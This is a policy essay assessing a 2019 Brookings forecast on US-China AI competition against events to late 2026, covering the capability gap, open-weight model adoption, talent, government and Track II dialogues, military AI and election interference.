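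The lag in months also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI found in the spring that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index and four months since January. It also estimates, from its trend for reasoning models, that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures differ partly because companies release models at intervals, so progress comes in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes comparing the trailing model with the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line. The first method underestimates the lag and the second overestimates it, so scaling01 prefers the third.

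### Side by side, or trailing substantially

Hass forecast in 2025 that the two countries would run "side-by-side" in AI and that neither would likely gain a decisive edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that the Chinese "are trailing substantially", in a clip Hass played on his June 2026 Brookings podcast. President Trump said that the United States was leading "by a lot".

The rankings at the time gave little support to Bessent's description. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on the Intelligence Index, and the top three models were within three points of each other, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). His description fits the December rankings much better. Hass's "new normal" of a gap below 2 percent has not lasted on any of these measures, but his broader claim about a decisive edge could still be right, because a country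 can be seven months behind for years without losing anything it cannot recover.

A country that is behind in AI can still hurt the leader. In October 2025, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Within weeks the two governments reached a truce in which China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended its extension of export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Better models did not protect the United States from this pressure, and its chip controls have not produced any lasting Chinese concession. So far, the forecast that neither country can impose its will on the other has held up better than the claim that they are level.

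A lead of months could matter more if AI speeds up AI research. In 祁's account, a company with a better model can use it to write training code, run experiments and find faults, so it develops the next model sooner, and that model speeds up the research again. American companies are also trying to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, a technique called distillation. In February, Anthropic said that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details. If Anthropic is right, blocking such accounts would remove one way American progress has helped Chinese developers.

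祁's main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, probably because the company uses AI so heavily in its own research. If an American company kept up that pace for a year while its Chinese rivals continued at the old one, a seven-month lead would grow to almost 18 months of progress at the old pace.

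The weak point is the assumption that the rivals do not speed up. Chinese developers also have capable coding models, and they narrowed the gap on several public measures in the months after October 2025. Either they were accelerating too, or those measures missed something that later showed up on the harder tests. 祁 accepts that compute shortages and diminishing returns could limit the process, and that nobody has shown a permanent advantage exists.

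On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman and Kyle Chan instead thought the benefits would depend on how widely a country used AI. Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders want AI in factories, hospitals and government services, and care less about being first to build a system that matches humans at every mental task. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web (2026). It also has many developers to draw on. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese companies.

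The case for adoption is persuasive if frontier progress stays roughly steady, because a seven-month-old model can still transform a factory. It is much weaker if research accelerates sharply, because the leader might then gain a military or scientific advantage before its rival had time to benefit from wider use. The evidence from 2026 does not settle which will happen.

### Two spheres

Hass and Balin feared a split over technology and standards, with Asia, Africa and the Middle East on China's side. They were thinking partly of 5G, where a country buys equipment and then keeps it for years. Open-weight models are different because an American company can download a Chinese model and run it on American chips on its own premises. Many model developers also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so switching supplier may take only a few changed lines of code.

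Chinese models are widely used outside China. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly and many people never use what they download. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, is a more direct measure. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of that traffic on average in the year to November 2025, and almost 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers looking for a good price, so the share among ordinary users was probably lower.

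Some American companies use these models openly. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Edelman said on the podcast that others had told him privately that they were uncomfortable with Chinese models but used them because they cost 5 percent as much. That is an extreme case. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that leading Chinese open-weight models cost between one-sixth and half as much as comparable closed ones.

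Regional use of American and Chinese AI partly matches the 2019 forecast. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek was used two to four times as much in Africa as in other regions. It put DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Sanctions and the absence of American services explain much of its share in the last three countries, none of which is in Africa or the Middle East. In Asia, India is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, while Singapore's national AI programme switched from Meta's models to Qwen in 2025 as the base for its work on South-East Asian languages.

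The Gulf states have moved towards the American side, at least in hardware. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems to reassure Washington. Yet K2 Think, which G42 helped release, is built on Qwen, and Saudi Aramco has run DeepSeek in its data centres.

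The separation is clearest between the two countries themselves. Beijing blocks ChatGPT, OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and Anthropic also refuses to serve majority Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Most other countries can buy from both. According to Edelman, Europeans worry about either choice because Washington could cut off an American service and Chinese models raise security concerns. Elham Tabassi, another contributor to the 2025 Brookings collection, warned that building open-weight models into infrastructure could also create lasting dependencies. Beijing could stop the release of new models, though it cannot switch off models already downloaded.

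Chinese developers may keep their strongest models closed for commercial reasons. The top Chinese model on Arena in March, from ByteDance, was closed, as are Alibaba's largest Qwen models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its parameters, which it promised to release by 4 November. When Artificial Analysis tested the model in October, it scored 46, while the best open-weight models available to download scored 32. If the strongest Chinese models stay closed, foreign customers will have to use them through Chinese companies, and the separate spheres that Hass and Balin warned of in 2019 will become more likely. For now, most of the regions they named use a mix of chips, cloud services and models from both countries.

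### The 70 percent estimate

Hass and Balin cited an estimate that the United States and China would receive 70 percent of the $15.7 trillion in gains expected from AI by 2030. The original PricewaterhouseCoopers report, *Sizing the Prize* (2017), gave that share to China and North America. It estimated gains of $7.0 trillion for China and $3.7 trillion for North America, together 68 percent of the total. The United States would take most of the North American gain, but the report did not forecast the American share separately.

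Brookings also changed the estimate's meaning when repeating it. Its 2019 event page, *How the U.S. and China can compete and cooperate on artificial intelligence*, called it 70 percent of the "profits" from AI, but PricewaterhouseCoopers had modelled GDP, which includes wages and much else besides profits.

PricewaterhouseCoopers expected China to gain almost twice as much from AI as North America by 2030. Even in 2030, nobody will be able to observe how large each economy would have been without AI. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to The Next Web. Those figures leave out state funding, which is more important in China, and investment may not turn into growth, but they still make such a large Chinese advantage look doubtful.

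### Talent, immigration and research

Hass and Balin wanted the United States to build on its strengths in private investment, education and immigration. Private investment has grown enormously, but on education and immigration the US government has mostly done the opposite of what they advised.

Hass and Balin had wanted easier immigration for leading innovators and a revival of the "research triangle" of universities, government laboratories and companies. In the 2025 Brookings collection, Nicol Turner Lee wrote that the Trump administration was dismantling the triangle Hass had praised. She reported that cuts to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, had reduced computer science funding by 31 percent. The administration also revoked and then reinstated 1,800 student visas in April 2025, and threatened to revoke those of Chinese students in critical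 fields. In September it imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers.

The Trump administration asked to cut the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress cut it by only about 3 percent. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. The United States still has more of them than any other country. China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

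None of this has yet ended the United States' lead in models, which is unsurprising because most of the people who built this year's best models trained or arrived in the country years ago. A student who chose another country in 2025 would only now be starting a research career.

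## Talks between the governments and the risks they were meant to manage

Hass and Balin forecast that many conversations about managing AI would begin outside government, and the best-documented one did so within a year. In October 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing held the first round of a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. The two governments did not hold their own AI talks until May 2024.

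Brookings therefore helped make its own scholars' forecast come true, and Hass himself takes part in the dialogue. In *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a Brookings webinar that Hass moderated, Chris Meserole, a co-founder of the dialogue, said it began in "2018 or so". If he is right, Hass may already have known of the plan when he called such talks likely. But Xiao Qian of Tsinghua remembered Brookings proposing the dialogue in July 2019, six months after the essay appeared.

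But the forecast also has support from outside Brookings. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023. These meetings also took place before the governments' first talks.

### What the experts did

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing for the first few years. In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail, and Meserole thought these memos were among the most useful things the teams did. If American officials believe that China is deploying military AI without understanding its faults, they have a reason to cut their own safety work to keep up, and Chinese officials can reason the same way. The memos weakened that reason by showing that experts on both sides knew about the faults.

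Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote war-game scenarios about accidents in which nobody could tell which country was responsible. When the delegations met in person, Americans and Chinese played some of them on the same team.

By April 2024 the two teams agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", though "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Hass and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who led the American team, described these points in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. In August 2024 the teams published a glossary, which began by comparing the two governments' definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" without trying to merge them.

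### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety, while Xinhua mentioned only a dialogue between governments. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common aims the talks could become "another forum for ritual airing of grievances", and that trying to settle export controls there would be a "nonstarter".

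The two governments met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the meeting went much as the warning suggested. Technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides announced no agreement.

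In *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast from July 2026, Hass called the attempt "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome, and that diplomats should align these before any new talks. Better preparation would probably have helped, but it would not have removed China's grievance about chips, which the Biden administration did not intend to resolve through negotiation.

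Biden and Xi still reached one concrete agreement. In Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said at the webinar that the Track II participants had already agreed on this principle and were proud to see the leaders endorse it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, attributed the progress to the glossary.

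Keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions was already American policy. The Pentagon committed to it in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. The timing still fits a Track II influence, and the Brookings roadmap had named the principle as a possible early win. Kahl ran Pentagon policy when the review came out, so the principle may have passed from government to Track II and back.

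The experts could still have helped by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese specialists would accept it. R. David Edelman, another participant, said on the July podcast that Track II lets people try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability". That deniability also makes it very hard for outsiders to trace an idea from a private meeting to a leaders' statement. The dialogue plausibly contributed to the Lima agreement, but nobody has shown that it caused the agreement.

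### Three summits in 2026

Trump returned to office two months after the Lima meeting, and the official talks lapsed while the Track II dialogue continued. In May 2026 he and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that Washington's account of the summit emphasized deals while Beijing's emphasized a doctrine, and that the two governments meant different things by "stability".

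Officials from the two countries discussed AI during a round of trade talks in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington and 28 months after the Geneva meeting. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

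*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except for what they call the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. One reason may be that the negotiations were rushed. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short and that specific issues would wait until November. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested that the two sides still had to define a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly,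 and what should happen if a government failed to report one.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the trade talks, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

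Bessent gave more detail the next day, in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but later spoke only of a "major military operation". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign.

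| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Talks to address risks and improve AI safety | A dialogue between governments on AI |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about Chinese misuse of AI | Objections to American restrictions |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meeting again by November, and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue", meeting again in November, and an incident channel |
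| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | AI should stay "always under human control" |

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. A caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, published on 24 November, still described it as scheduled for that month. According to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), Bessent said in September that senior officials would discuss AI in Shenzhen. The governments may therefore count a meeting there as the second session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

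Hass and Balin recommended "mutual reassurance", a joint commitment by leaders to manage competition over AI and encourage cooperation where both sides would benefit. They complained in 2019 that senior officials hardly discussed the subject. Presidents now discuss it several times a year, and the matching texts of September come close to the "parallel messaging" that Hass and Balin wanted. It is unclear whether either side feels reassured, and the United States tightened its chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

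### Talking while racing

Hass and Balin argued that a zero-sum framing gives the two countries a "disincentive to coordinate on shared challenges". If they meant that rivals in a race would not talk, the 2026 talks have proved them wrong. Berkowitz noted that Trump had said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race.

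There is decent evidence that rivalry reduced what the talks achieved, even though it did not prevent them. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is the mechanism Hass and Balin described. In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xiao Qian said that each new set of sanctions also made the private Track II dialogue more difficult.

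Hass and Edelman attributed the return to talks to fear of a common danger. Edelman said both countries worried that terrorists or other non-state groups would use AI to make biological weapons or break into computer systems. Hass thought the most pressing issue was AI-aided cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Neither government gains if a third party uses AI to start an epidemic. Edelman compared the situation to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow negotiated over shared dangers without trusting each other. The comparison is slightly at odds with the 2019 essay, which treated Cold War language as an obstacle to cooperation.

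Both men want these talks to succeed, and their evidence is mostly what officials and experts have told them. The trade truce offers a more ordinary explanation for the talks. Trump and Xi planned to meet four times in 2026 and needed things to announce, and their trade negotiators were already meeting regularly. An analysis hosted by Fudan University in Shanghai calls the negotiators' channel relatively frequent and stable. The two governments may have met because of the truce and discussed AI because of shared fear. If so, the AI talks could lapse again when the two countries next quarrel over tariffs.

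### Military AI beyond nuclear weapons

The essay's most serious warning was that AI could make a confrontation between American and Chinese forces escalate before humans could stop it. No such confrontation is publicly known, so the warning remains untested.

The two governments have agreed on very little outside nuclear weapons. In Lima, Biden and Xi also promised to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but that wording gives no standard for judging whether either military has complied. In Shenzhen, according to Bessent, the leaders added a limit on conventional weapons, though his two accounts of it differ widely. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the limit would work. At a wider summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a joint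 declaration, but the United States and China did not.

The two militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but a working telephone line could help with accidents like those in Schneider's war games, where neither side intended the first shot. It would help less if the weapons acted before the two sides could talk.

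Even a clear promise of human control would be hard to check, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside of a missile or drone how much its software decides. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant in the Track II dialogue, said the same problem had affected agreed norms for cyberspace, where governments could not verify each other's behaviour and ended up trading accusations. In 2019, Hass and Balin gave the example of Obama and Xi's 2015 agreement not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, which was followed within a few years by reports that China had started again.

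### Elections

Hass and Balin warned that AI "may enable even more intrusive interference" in elections. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that a group linked to the Chinese state had spread AI-generated material during Taiwan's presidential election that January, including a fake recording of a former candidate endorsing another candidate. Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state-backed group use AI content in this way in a foreign election, but it found little sign that the material had changed many minds.

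Beijing has been more careful in the United States. American intelligence officials said in September 2024 that China was using AI to influence views of China and amplify divisive issues, but was not trying to decide the presidential race. Some Chinese accounts attacked individual candidates for Congress. In the 2025 Brookings collection, the political scientist Diana Fu also judged that Beijing had been restrained in the United States.

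Evidence since then shows more preparation for AI propaganda in the United States than use of it. In June 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts on both sides of American political arguments. Two months later, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had built an AI propaganda system and compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress. The researchers found signs that GoLaxy had targeted Hong Kong and Taiwan, but no signs that it had run a campaign in the United States. It is too early to judge the November 2026 midterm elections, since US intelligence agencies took four months to publish their findings on the 2020 vote.

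Hass and Balin thought the two countries should discuss limits on political interference, perhaps starting with Track II talks. In 2024 Hass and Kahl suggested practical questions for the governments, such as whom to call when a deepfake made in one country starts spreading in the other. The new incident channel could be used for such calls, but the September texts do not mention elections or deepfakes.

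### Baidu, health and driverless cars

The essay's example of cooperation between companies did not last. Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in October 2018 and left in 2020, when Wired linked its departure to strained relations between the two countries. In May 2024, the Chinese AI developer Zhipu signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at a summit in Seoul, though signing a common list is much easier than working together.

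Hass and Balin saw the most room for joint work in civilian uses of AI, but their hopes have fared worst in this area. They suggested that the two countries work together on using AI to diagnose and cure diseases. But in April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China from its restricted databases, which hold the kind of genetic and medical records this work needs. China also limits exports of its citizens' genetic data. Hass and Balin also suggested common standards for products such as driverless cars. In January 2025, however, the US Commerce Department banned Chinese software for connected and self-driving cars from the American market, starting with 2027 models, because it feared spying and sabotage.

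In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement for five years. It still allows joint work in fields such as weather and public health, but the two governments narrowed it to basic research, and the American side excluded critical and emerging technologies.

In 2024, the United States and China each supported the other's UN resolution on AI. They have made no comparable joint effort on job losses, which Hass and Balin expected to trouble both societies early, although the dialogue's remit of "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include them.
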